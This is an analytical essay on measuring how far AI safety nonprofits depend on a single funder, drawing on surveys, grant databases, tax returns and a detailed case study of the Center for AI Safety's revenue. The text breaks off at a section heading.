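For its *EA Meta Funding Survey*, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) asked organizations and individuals who had sought money for "meta" projects about their experience with funding. Meta projects help other people do good, for example by training them or comparing causes. The survey was open to anyone who qualified, so it has no response rate. CEARCH found no strong evidence that funders favored applicants from the US and UK, but advised readers to be skeptical because the sample was small and unrepresentative.

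Another open call, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, came after Good Ventures withdrew from several areas. The person asking added, "Have you managed to replace it?" and knew of one detailed public example, Wild Animal Initiative, where another foundation had filled the funding gap through 2026. Organizations that still had their Good Ventures money had no reason to reply, however much they depended on it.

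The survey that comes closest to answering this question covers a neighboring field. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports what the Fund's grantees said about their finances that February. The Fund pools money from 14 foundations and was supporting 30 organizations, mostly concerned with AI's effects on rights and democracy. Grantees named 41 philanthropic funders but relied heavily on three of them, especially for core costs. The Fund considered the grantees vulnerable if any of the three changed its priorities.

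The Fund couldn't easily turn these answers into largest-funder shares. It let grantees reply in any format to save them work, and warned that the results were hard to compare. Two-thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of the foundations behind the Fund. These grantees received that foundation's money both directly and through the Fund, so any that listed the two separately would have understated their dependence on the foundation.

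### What insiders have said

Holden Karnofsky gave the most direct account from a funder in a 2021 podcast interview, where he said that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half the funding of "a lot of EA organizations", and sometimes 95%. He denied that it had a fixed limit of 50%, but said it grew more reluctant as its share approached 100%.

Karnofsky also explained that Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes set the size of a grant by estimating how much money was available to the organization from all likely funders, then contributing in proportion to Open Philanthropy's share of that total. This share had often been about two-thirds. If Open Philanthropy had provided two-thirds of every grantee's funding, and each had raised the rest elsewhere, all of them would have been dependent at the 50% threshold and none at 75%.

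In late 2024, an adviser to one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds wrote that organizations eligible for Good Ventures money often received 80% of their funding from it. The adviser guessed that only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money was available to groups in the categories Good Ventures avoided. Some of those groups may depend just as heavily on another funder.

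These people were well placed to know, and both accounts make it believable that many organizations depend on a single funder. But neither account lists the organizations or states the period it covers. "Often" could mean a third of grantees or nearly all of them, and Karnofsky was talking about effective altruist organizations in general, many of which don't work on AI.

### What donor-side totals imply

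If one donor supplies a fraction S of a field's income, the organizations that depend on that donor must together receive at least 2S − 1 of that income.

CEARCH counted $419 million in grants for effective altruist meta work from 2021 to 2023, leaving out FTX money because of efforts to claw it back. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million, or 71%. If the recipients had no other income, those that depended on Open Philanthropy must have received at least 43% of the money.

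CEARCH's figures also imply a minimum number of dependent organizations. CEARCH reported that the top ten received 31% of the funding. If these were the ten largest recipients, they averaged 3.1% each, and no other organization can have received more than that. Reaching 43% would therefore take at least four more, so at least 14 organizations depended on Open Philanthropy over the three years. The true minimum is lower if CEARCH missed substantial fees or gifts that recipients received. The calculation doesn't show what fraction of organizations the 14 represent, and many of them may not have worked on AI.

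A similar argument, made two years after FTX collapsed, goes too far. Its author estimated that Open Philanthropy provided 89% of effective altruist funding in 2023, or $691 million of about $778 million. The author correctly inferred that Open Philanthropy's average share of organizations' funding, weighted by size, had to be about 89% unless they had outside money, but then concluded that most organizations couldn't diversify. That doesn't follow, because a few large organizations could account for most of the dependence.

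The 89% figure also excludes $318 million attributed to GiveWell, on the grounds that much of it came from outside the movement. Including it would reduce Open Philanthropy's share to 63%, assuming no double-counting. The minimum possible share of the money that went to dependent organizations would then fall from 78% to 26%.

Funding totals for AI safety show almost nothing about how many organizations depend on a single funder. The adviser who mentioned 80% put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money at more than 50%, which guarantees only that at least one organization depends on Good Ventures. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's share of tracked funding since 2017 at roughly 30% to 40%, which is too low to guarantee even that.

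### Twelve organizations

The organizations in this table are a convenience sample, chosen because some of their figures were public and because they vary in size and kind of work. Each share is the largest funder's portion of the income shown, given as a range where the records are consistent with more than one value.

| Organization | Period | Income | Largest identifiable funder | Largest funder's share | Main source |
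|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | June 2022 to October 2026 | $50.1 million in listed donations | Coefficient Giving | 96% | Its own funder list |
| Redwood Research | 2021–2023 | $35.3 million in contributions | Open Philanthropy | 81% | Tax returns and grant lists |
| Constellation | 2023 | About $6.0 million | Open Philanthropy, through Redwood | About 50% to 82% | Tax return data |
| Future of Life Institute | 2021 | At least $665.8 million | Vitalik Buterin | Almost certainly above 75% | Longterm Wiki |
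| Resolution | First year, from July 2026 | $108 million base grant | Coefficient Giving | 100% | Its own announcement |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | At founding | $15 million | Macroscopic's predecessor | 100% | EA Forum |
| Partnership on AI | 2020–2024 | $35.0 million in total support | Not named | 4% to about 50% | Schedule A |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2025 | About $6.3 million | MATS, a customer | 19% to 49% | Its own fundraising appeal |
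| METR | 2024 | $13.6 million | Audacious Project | Unknown | Tax return and announcement |
| Future of Life Foundation | Not stated | About $78 million | Future of Life Institute | 32% to nearly 100% | Impala |
| BlueDot Impact | Three years from 2025 | Unknown | Coefficient Giving, $25.6 million | Unknown | Coefficient Giving |
| Safe AI Forum | Not stated | Unknown | Open Philanthropy, $1.2 million | Unknown | Longterm Wiki |

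The first six organizations depended on a single funder at the 50% threshold. Partnership on AI and Lightcone almost certainly didn't, and the last four disclose too little to tell. Between 6 and 10 of the 12 were therefore dependent, or 50% to 83%. At the 75% threshold, Constellation also becomes uncertain, so the range is 5 to 10, or 42% to 83%.

Two of the six dependent organizations relied on someone other than Coefficient Giving. One was the Future of Life Institute. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency that Longterm Wiki values at $665.8 million. Other donors would have had to give more than $220 million that year to bring Buterin's share below 75%, which is unlikely because so few funders give that much.

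Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists grants of $100,000 to $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. They total $626,000, less than a thousandth of Buterin's gift. The Institute had relied on a big donor before. Campos and Schiff describe a $10 million gift from Elon Musk in 2015, soon after its founding. A researcher who looked only for dependence on Coefficient would miss the Institute, one of the field's largest cases of reliance on a single funder.

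The Future of Life Foundation is a separate organization that got $25 million from the Institute. Impala puts this at 32% of the Foundation's funding, which implies a total of about $78 million. The only other funder Impala lists is the donation platform Every.org, at less than 1%. The largest funder's share depends on who gave the remaining two-thirds. It is the Institute's 32% if the money came from many donors, about 68% if it came from one other donor, and nearly 100% if it came from the Institute by another route.

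A public charity is very unlikely to have supplied more than half of Partnership on AI's support. The figures in the partnership's Schedule A allow for a share just over half, but only if a single company or other capped donor gave all of the $15.0 million above the cap and everyone else gave almost nothing. That is implausible because every company in the partnership contributes each year.

The table includes BlueDot Impact, a British organization, and the Safe AI Forum, which works on AI policy, partly to show what funding information is missing for many smaller groups. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot averages $8.5 million a year, so BlueDot depended on Coefficient unless it raised more than that elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum received $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy in two grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*, and $580,000 from Jaan Tallinn in a Survival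 and Flourishing Fund round. Open Philanthropy gave 67% of the combined amount, but the Forum may have had other donors.

The count depends on which income is measured and which organizations are included. The 96% figure for Epoch is a share of donations, and the share of all its income could be as low as 48%. Using all income would make Epoch's dependence uncertain at both thresholds and lower the minimum number of dependent organizations to five at 50% and four at 75%. The figures for Resolution and the Cooperative AI Foundation date from when they began, when having one funder is normal. Without those two, between four and eight of the remaining ten were dependent at the 50% threshold.

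Some of the organizations in the table are also linked. Constellation began as part of Redwood, and the Future of Life Institute funds the Future of Life Foundation, so the table gives less information than one of twelve unrelated organizations would. Even if the twelve were a random sample and exactly six depended on a single funder, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 25% to 75%.

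### Which organizations are easy to find

A count from public records can include only organizations whose funding someone has at least partly disclosed, which may make policy groups especially hard to include. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that only 35% of the North American think tanks that answered a survey disclose their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. A related Quincy Institute study found that 18 of the top 50 US think tanks disclose nothing about their funding.

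Some funders are also easier to find in public records than others. Coefficient publishes many of its grants with amounts, so its grantees can appear in a table like this one even if they publish nothing themselves. If a group is funded by one private individual, public records may not show who the donor is. A count will therefore tend to overstate the share of dependent organizations that rely on Coefficient.

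The estimate depends just as much on how the list of organizations is compiled. Combining several funders' grant lists favors organizations with many funders, because each funder is another chance to be found. Suppose half of all organizations have one funder and half have four equal funders, and each grant has a 50% chance of appearing on a public list. A researcher would find 50% of the single-funder organizations but 94% of those with four funders. Only 35% of the organizations found would depend on a single funder, although the true figure is 50%.

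Using one funder's list of grantees causes different problems. The European AI & Society Fund surveyed only its own grantees, and it acknowledged that far more organizations wanted to work on the same issues. A list of Coefficient's grantees would leave out groups that it turned down or that refuse its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients would be a better source of groups with other backers, but that fund tries to make its grantees more independent, so their funding may be unusually diversified.

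Lists made for other purposes need a lot of pruning before they can be used to measure dependence on a single funder. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes a list of organizations used to collect AI safety papers. It contains independent nonprofits such as Apart Research and FAR.AI, but also Anthropic, Google Research, Meta, several university centers, the UK AI Security Institute and a series of conference workshops. The list is sensible for finding papers, but using it unpruned to measure dependence would wrongly count the UK government's funding of its own institute as philanthropic concentration.

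Even among nonprofits, the set of AI safety organizations changes over time. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients by their current work, because many earlier grantees had switched to working mainly on AI in the previous year or two. A biosecurity group that made this switch might still have its old funders. Including such groups could make AI safety funding look more diversified than counting only organizations that have always worked on AI safety.

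Leaving out organizations that have closed can also distort the estimate. Suppose 50 of a field's 100 organizations are dependent, and a major funder leaves. If 20 of the dependent organizations and 5 of the others close, a researcher who then collected accounts from all 75 survivors would find that 30 of them, or 40%, had been dependent before the funder left, when the true figure was 50%. Projects inside host charities are particularly easy to miss, because they can end without a final return or a notice of dissolution.

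### Which organizations answer

A survey can reach groups that publish nothing, but the organizations that reply may differ from those that don't. CEARCH argued that people who had won funding were less likely to take its survey because they were busy with their projects, while people rejected by funders might welcome a chance to complain. In a survey about dependence, a group with one generous long-term grant might therefore ignore the invitation, while a group that had just lost its only funder might be eager to answer. These effects would bias the measured share of dependent groups in opposite directions, and it is hard to guess which is stronger.

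Fear may also distort what organizations say about their finances. The European AI & Society Fund found that its grantees were anxious about discussing their finances openly, in case it hurt their chances of getting grants. It promised not to share their answers outside its own team, even with its partner foundations, but it funded every organization it asked. An organization applying for a renewal might present itself as close to collapse or as well diversified, depending on what it thought the fund wanted to hear.

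Nonresponse can make the share of dependent organizations very uncertain. Suppose the Meta Coordination Forum's organizers had invited 54 organizations instead of 54 people and asked about their budgets, and 12 of the 19 that answered depended on a single funder. That would be 63% of respondents, but the share of all 54 could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 35 that didn't answer were dependent, to 87%, if all of them were.

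### A survey that would work

The central question could be:

> Over your last three completed financial years, what was your total income, and how much of it came from your largest source?

The instructions would need to count all money from the same person, family, company or government as one source, whether it arrives directly, through a foundation or through a donor-advised fund. A pooled fund would also count as one source, but respondents would tick a box to identify it so that researchers could test the effect of splitting it. Respondents would leave out money they passed on as grants and say whether they record multi-year grants all at once. Organizations less than three years old would report on the period since they began, and researchers would show them separately.

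Respondents who won't give exact amounts could choose a band: under 25%, 25% to 49%, 50% to 74%, 75% to 89%, or 90% and above.

A second question should cover the same thing for general support, which is money an organization can spend on anything. For example, during an emergency fundraising campaign in 2025, Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events and a training program, described its funding as more diverse than that of most similar groups. It could find money for particular research projects fairly easily, but its general support for community-building depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down, project grants couldn't fill the gap. A question about total income alone would have missed most of this dependence.

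The survey can ask for the funder's category, such as foundation, individual, company or government, instead of its name. That would be enough for the main result, and organizations would have less to fear from answering. Whoever runs the survey shouldn't make grants to the respondents. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Breaking the Mold Year 3 Final Instruments* (2025), a questionnaire for nonprofits that received large gifts from MacKenzie Scott, is a good model. It tells respondents that Scott's team has no part in the research and isn't paying for it, and that the Center will know who answered but will keep their responses confidential.

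The sampling list should draw on several funders' grants, tax records, charity registers, host charities' project pages, training programs' alumni and the organizations' own suggestions. To qualify, a group might need to have its own budget and spend at least half of it on AI safety. The list should include groups that closed within the past three years, since their former directors could still answer. On Think Tanks' *Annual think tank state of the sector report* (2025) shows that a much larger directory of this kind is possible. It draws on answers from 333 think tanks in 102 countries and a directory of more than 3,800. But the number of respondents is only about 9% of the number in the directory, so a large directory doesn't by itself make the answers representative.

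Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how many organizations are missing from both. If one list has 120 organizations, another has 90, and 60 appear on both, the estimated total is 120 × 90 ÷ 60, or 180. Together the lists contain 150 different organizations, so about 30 are missing. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an organization more likely to be on the other. In AI safety it probably does, because funders copy each other and well-connected groups appear on most lists, so the real number missing would be higher.

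In a field this small, getting the chosen organizations to reply is harder than choosing a large enough sample, and it matters more. If the final list had 200 organizations, answers from 66 chosen at random would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If researchers picked 80 at random and persuaded 72 to answer, and 43 of those were dependent, the share among the 80 would be between 54% and 64%, depending on the eight that didn't answer. If they emailed all 200 and got 72 replies with the same result, the share among the 200 could be anywhere from 22% to 86%.

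Tax records could help with the organizations that never reply. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) used 3.6 million machine-readable returns from 685,397 US nonprofits to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, among organizations that fund or carry out research. The same method would give a minimum for the largest funder's share at many of the American AI safety organizations that didn't reply. It would miss some funding, such as direct gifts from individuals and companies. But researchers could also apply it to the organizations that did reply, measure how far the tax records understated their shares, and adjust the other estimates accordingly.

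## Why do recipients' accounts and donors' totals disagree?

Donor-side totals and organizations' accounts would disagree even if nobody made a mistake, because they count different money. A donor-side total can include a student's stipend, which an organization's accounts leave out, but it omits the client fees that the accounts include. Donor-side totals also disagree with one another, because the people who compile them choose different funders, years and kinds of work.

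### Three donor-side totals

An overview of AI safety funding, published online in 2023 and last updated in January 2025, adds up grants from the main funders' public databases. It counts research on risks from advanced AI but leaves out work on nearer problems such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. For 2023, it puts AI safety grants at about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, so Open Philanthropy gave 57% of the three funders' total.

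The author also estimated what other sources spent. The biggest item was about $32 million a year for the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture. The author guessed how many people worked on safety at each company and doubled their salaries to cover other costs. Academic research added $11 million, mostly from a National Science Foundation program. This figure is very rough, because the author chose $1 million a year for the rest of academic funding from a range of $220,000 to $64 million. Small donors added about $2 million. Including all of these sources lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 37%.

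Manifund's funder bulletin covers more grantmakers. Its 2025 entries total about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that, or 72%. The bulletin has no 2025 entry for the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Astralis gave $30 million of that in 2025, including it would lower Coefficient's share to 69%.

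The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's $1 billion is 54% of that. But the $1 billion is its budget for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, so Coefficient's share of AI safety money may well be lower.

| Donor-side total | Year | Amount | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online overview, three main funders | 2023 | $80 million | 57% |
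| Online overview, with companies, academia and small donors | 2023 | $125 million | 37% |
| Manifund, reported or estimated giving | 2025 | $566 million | 72% |
| Manifund, expected giving | 2026 | $1.85 billion | 54% |

These estimates keep changing. In summer 2026 Manifund expected Longview Philanthropy to direct $350 million that year, but by November it expected $200 million. Manifund also raised its estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million after the Fund announced its main round. Figures for past years change too. One of Coefficient's two relevant funds listed $97 million in grants for 2025, but two weeks later it listed $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed some dates or categories.

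The tech-culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt counts by donor instead. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She was mapping hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research when arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

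Such a total depends heavily on one gift. Buterin's 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute, worth about $665 million, was roughly twice the $336 million that the online overview attributes to Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants over its whole history. Together, the two amounts come to $1.0 billion. The overview's main chart omits Buterin's gift, which would have dwarfed everything else in it.

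Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map gives a total of $2.879 billion, which combines past grants, transfers between organizations and projected funding. Recipients' accounts could not add up to that figure, because transfers count the same money twice and projected funding may never arrive. Dividing Coefficient's grants by $2.879 billion would not give its share of any particular year's funding, so the result can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

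### A bridge from grants to revenue

A researcher can convert the total that donors report into recipients' revenue in six steps. In this invented example, donors report $500 million of grants in a year, including $350 million from the biggest donor. The researcher wants to know the revenue of AI safety organizations that have their own accounts.

| Step | Total | From the biggest donor | Biggest donor's share |
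|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that donors report | $500 million | $350 million | 70% |
| Subtract regrants that appear twice | $480 million | $350 million | 73% |
| Subtract grants to individuals | $450 million | $340 million | 76% |
| Subtract universities and large think tanks | $350 million | $250 million | 71% |
| Add unpublished grants | $390 million | $280 million | 72% |
| Add small gifts, fees, contracts and investment income | $470 million | $280 million | 60% |
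| Adjust for timing | $380 million | $190 million | 50% |

The biggest donor gave 70% of the grants and supplied 50% of the organizations' revenue, and both figures are correct. To get from the first figure to the second, the researcher first removes regrants and grants to individuals. This raises the donor's share, because those grants come disproportionately from smaller funders. Adding fees and small gifts then lowers the share, since the biggest donor supplies none of these. Subtracting $90 million that the donor promised this year, but that recipients will record as revenue later, lowers it further.

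Even the final 50% doesn't show how many organizations depend on the donor.

### What to subtract

The double-counting in Manifund's 2025 figures is probably small. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through Manifund that year, so that money may be counted in both the Fund's $15 million and Manifund's $6 million. Counting it only once would raise Coefficient's share by about 0.2 percentage points.

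The 2026 figures overlap more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round includes $29 million from Moskovitz, and he tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If this money is additional to Coefficient's $1 billion, the bulletin doesn't count it twice, but it comes from the same fortune. Adding it to Coefficient's row raises that row's 2026 share from 54% to 56%. The Long-Term Future Fund's last $3.7 million is counted twice, because most of it is going to Lightcone Commons and the rest to the new Transformative AI Fund, which both have their own rows.

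Government programs can also contain philanthropic money. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. A total that includes the whole program and all of Open Philanthropy's grants counts the $5 million twice.

Regranted money also appears more than once in recipients' combined revenue, so a researcher who removes regrants only from the donors' total replaces one mismatch with another.

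Grants to individuals don't appear in any recipient's published accounts. BlueDot's 1,276 grants average about $7,200, and many go to people who are changing careers or trying out a project. Large funders also make such grants. Open Philanthropy once recommended a total of $113,372 for individuals' work and study on AI risk. But these grants are a bigger part of small funders' giving. The online overview puts the median Long-Term Future Fund grant at $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants.

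Some grants in a donor's total are never paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first announced $64.58 million in recommendations for its 2026 main round, and by mid-October had cut the total to $63.13 million. It had publicly withdrawn one recommendation, for an individual researcher, after paying him an earlier, smaller grant.

Investments also make recipients' accounts and donors' totals disagree. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies they fund. The cash a company receives for its shares isn't revenue, but the donation of those shares is revenue for the malaria charity, so the money appears as income in the charity's accounts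 and not in the company's. The amounts may be large. According to the charity, Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

The $32 million for companies' safety teams also has to be subtracted, because it is an estimate of internal spending and no outside organization received it.

University accounts are too broad to show how much a research group depends on one funder. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The university's revenue runs to billions of dollars, so even if an AI safety funder were the group's only backer, it would supply nowhere near half of that. Open Philanthropy also gave $500,000 over two years to a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its collaboration with the Center.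 To calculate the group's largest-funder share, a researcher would need the group's own budget, including whatever the charity paid for.

RAND, a research institute that works mainly for the US government and takes in several hundred million dollars a year, is a similar case. Its part of the Audacious Project's award for joint work with METR was about $21 million. If RAND booked all of that in a year when its revenue was $400 million, the Audacious Project would have supplied 5% of its revenue. If the team doing the work had a budget of $30 million, the Audacious Project would have supplied 70% of the team's budget.

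The low figure is the right one for judging whether RAND would survive without the Audacious Project, and the high figure for judging whether its AI team would keep its staff. RAND's tax return gives only the institute's total, so anyone counting from returns should either leave RAND out or ask it for the team's budget. Including the whole institute would also distort a revenue-weighted average, because revenue from RAND's other work would outweigh that of dozens of small AI safety groups.

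### What to add

Public grant lists miss some of the largest grants. As of November 2026, the database of Coefficient's grants didn't include the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These grants total at least $240 million. The database then listed $287 million for 2026 from the two funds that Manifund uses for its total, so it contained little more than half of the money Coefficient was known to have committed.

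The gap for 2025 looks smaller. Coefficient reported committing $351 million that year to technical safety, security and the training of new researchers. Its main AI fund lists $324 million, including policy work, so at least $27 million is missing from its list. That money could be unpublished, or some of it could be in Coefficient's other fund.

Funders' labels cause further omissions. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of about $1.65 million to a British AI safety research center, but lists it under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. A total of only the grants labeled as AI risk would omit it, although the center's accounts would include it.

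Manifund's larger database, Trace, is meant to fill such gaps. It covers about $2.8 billion in grants to more than 1,800 recipients since 2003, drawn from funders' lists, tax returns and recipients' own disclosures. Manifund says that AI does most of the sorting by cause, and that the totals for funders that don't report their donations are best guesses. These guesses improve donor-side totals but don't identify recipients. For example, Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, but itemizes only 9% of it. The other $43 million can't be assigned to specific recipients, so the fund may be some organization's largest funder without Trace showing it.

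The rest of the missing revenue comes from people and companies that aren't usually considered AI safety funders. In 2025, Lightcone took in more from its venue than from its donors, and none of the venue income would appear on a funder's list. Contracts, bank interest and hundreds of small monthly gifts are missing for the same reason. Donor-side totals therefore overstate how much recipients depend on big funders, especially for groups that sell something.

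### Adjusting for timing

Donors can date the same grant by when they announce it, approve it or pay it. By late September 2026, for example, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs, approved agreements worth more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. Recipients' accounts may not match any of these totals, because the rules for when to record a grant depend on the country and on the grant's conditions.

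Recipients' announcements can mix dates too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments FAR.AI secured in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. FAR.AI's 2025 tax return could show much less than $30 million if some of these commitments are conditional, or more if FAR.AI also earned fees or received money under older conditional grants. The announcement is good evidence that FAR.AI had several funders, but a researcher shouldn't use the $30 million as the denominator for 2025.

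### Where an organization begins and ends

Funders usually list a group's name, but accounts cover a legal entity. A group can have several entities, share one with others, or move from one to another.

The Centre for the Governance of AI files accounts in more than one country. Suppose a similar policy institute has a US and a British entity. A foundation gives $6 million to the US entity, which passes $4 million of it to the British one. Each entity also raises $1 million from other donors.

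| Accounts used | Income | From the foundation | Foundation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entity only | $7 million | $6 million | 86% |
| British entity only | $5 million | None directly | 0% |
| Both, simply added together | $12 million | $6 million | 50% |
| Both, without the transfer between them | $8 million | $6 million | 75% |

The institute has $8 million of outside income, so the correct figure is 75%. The British accounts alone would make the US entity look like the main funder, at 80%. Real cases also involve two currencies and perhaps two financial years, and a charity's accounts may not show which income came from a sister organization.

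Because US law limits how much charities can lobby, some groups have a separate advocacy arm, such as the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. If a donor gives $3 million of a charity's $8 million income and all $2 million of its advocacy arm's income, that donor supplies 38% of the charity's income but 50% of the combined income. The combined figure is more informative when the same people run both organizations and losing the donor would force them to cut staff in both.

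When a project sits inside a host charity, also called a fiscal sponsor, the host's accounts cover other groups as well. Sometimes the host isn't a charity. In October 2022 and April 2023, Open Philanthropy made grants of $457,000 and $245,000 to Conjecture, an AI company, for the London program of the researcher training scheme now called MATS. A list sorted by recipient would show the $702,000 under Conjecture, so a researcher looking for MATS might miss it.

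METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, and later moved to a separate entity. A 2023 grant of $325,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is listed under the old name. METR's own return for 2024, as ProPublica reproduces it, starts from zero. Dividing three years of donors' grants to the team by METR's revenue under its own name would therefore compare three years of grants with one year of income.

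When organizations merge, a researcher has to decide whether to count their earlier funding. Timaeus, a research group, started with $143,000 in 2023 from four people who allocate money through Manifund, and later merged with Resolution. A researcher could treat Resolution as a new organization with one funder or as a continuation of Timaeus with several. The $160 million grant is so large that Coefficient's share would be close to 100% either way, but the choice could change the result for a merger between groups of similar size.

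For most purposes, it makes sense to combine entities that share leadership and a budget, subtract transfers between them, and treat a hosted project as its own organization if it can supply its own accounts. A study has to apply the same rules to every group. Otherwise, a researcher could change the number of dependent organizations just by splitting some and merging others.

### The Center for AI Safety

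The Center for AI Safety does technical research, training and advocacy from San Francisco. Its tax returns show revenue of $6.66 million in 2022, $16.09 million in 2023 and $10.24 million in 2024. It formed in April 2022, so the first figure covers less than nine months.

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile that draws on funders' tax filings, lists two grants from the Good Ventures Foundation, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729, both dated 2023. Together they total $9.19 million, which is 57% of the Center's revenue for 2023, 40% of its revenue for 2022 and 2023 combined, and 28% of its revenue for all three years.

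But two of the grants are missing. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) dates the original $5.16 million grant to November 2022 and links to three later ones. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the first of these, $1,433,000 mostly for a fellowship for philosophers, to February 2023. The second, $4,025,729 for general support, followed in April, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2023) calls the last, $1,866,559 in October 2023, an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations as the funder withdrew. The four grants total $12.49 million.

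| Grants counted | Share of 2023 revenue | Share of 2022–2023 revenue | Share of 2022–2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on Grantable's list, $9.19 million | 57% | 40% | 28% |
| All four, $12.49 million | 78% | 55% | 38% |

The Center counts as dependent over both one year and two when all four grants are included. The table puts the whole $12.49 million, including the exit grant, in 2023. If the Center didn't book the exit grant until 2024, the share for 2023 falls to 66%, still well above half.

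It isn't clear why the tax data leave out $3.3 million. Good Ventures lists the exit grant on its own website, so the foundation was clearly involved, but another payer may have sent the money. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors donor-advised funds, gave the Center $1,455,200 in 2023, only $22,200 more than the fellowship grant. That could be a coincidence, since many donors use the same sponsor. No grant on Grantable's list is close in size to the exit grant.

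The date of the first grant matters more. If the Center recorded the $5.16 million in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy awarded it, Open Philanthropy supplied 77% of the Center's revenue that year and 46% in 2023. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists $6,658,500 in contributions for 2022, so it seems possible that the Center recorded the grant that year.

Those contributions may instead have come from FTX. In October 2023, lawyers for the bankrupt exchange sought to investigate $6.5 million that they said it had paid the Center between May and September 2022. The Center can't have booked both that and the $5.16 million as 2022 income, because together they far exceed its total income for the year. It also doesn't seem to have set FTX's money aside to repay. At the end of the year it had assets of $5.94 million and a surplus since its formation of $5.84 million, which leaves only about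 $100,000 of liabilities.

So the Center's 2022 income probably came almost entirely from FTX, and the Center probably booked Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2023, as the tax data also indicate. If so, FTX would have supplied 98% of the Center's revenue in 2022, and Open Philanthropy 78% in 2023. Over three years, Open Philanthropy's share is 38% and FTX's is 20%, so a researcher who looked only at the pooled figures would conclude that the Center had never depended on a single main funder. Pooling usually corrects for unusual years, but here it hides the change from one main funder to another.

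A donor-side total would count the same events differently. Open Philanthropy gave the Center $5.16 million in 2022 and $7.33 million in 2023 by award date, while the Center's accounts probably show nothing from it in 2022 and $12.49 million in 2023. A donor-side total might also omit FTX's money. The online overview leaves out FTX grants made after the start of August 2022, because the bankruptcy could force recipients to return them, and CEARCH left out FTX money altogether.

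Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an automated profile, includes a summary written by ChatGPT, which states that the Center does not rely on any funder for half or more of its revenue. The summary describes the 2024 filing year, when the Center's revenue was $10.2 million and the largest grant in Impala's records was just over $1.9 million, or 19%. Open Philanthropy's big grants had ended by then. A reader could easily take the statement as a description of the Center in general, but by the same test, the Center did rely on one funder for at least half of its revenue in 2023.

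The statement is uncertain even for 2024. Grantable lists $2.3 million in grants to the Center that year, none larger than $1.1 million. If the $1.9 million grant listed by Impala is separate from these, the two databases account for $4.2 million. That leaves about $6 million, or 59% of the Center's revenue, with no identified source, and one person could have given most of it directly.

Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists $1 million from Tallinn in 2024. This may be part of the unexplained $6 million, or it may have arrived through one of the donor-advised fund sponsors that Grantable already counts. If it is part of the $6 million, about $5.0 million remains unexplained, or 49% of the year's revenue. In that case, no donor whose gifts are all unidentified could have supplied half of the revenue, but a donor who gave both directly and through one of the listed payers still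 could have.

Grantable's profile lists Good Ventures as the Center's largest recorded funder, with $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in grants recorded for 2023 and 2024. That is 71% of the recorded grants but only 35% of the Center's revenue over those two years, because the database lists a source for just under half of that revenue.

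## What does a high share from one funder show?

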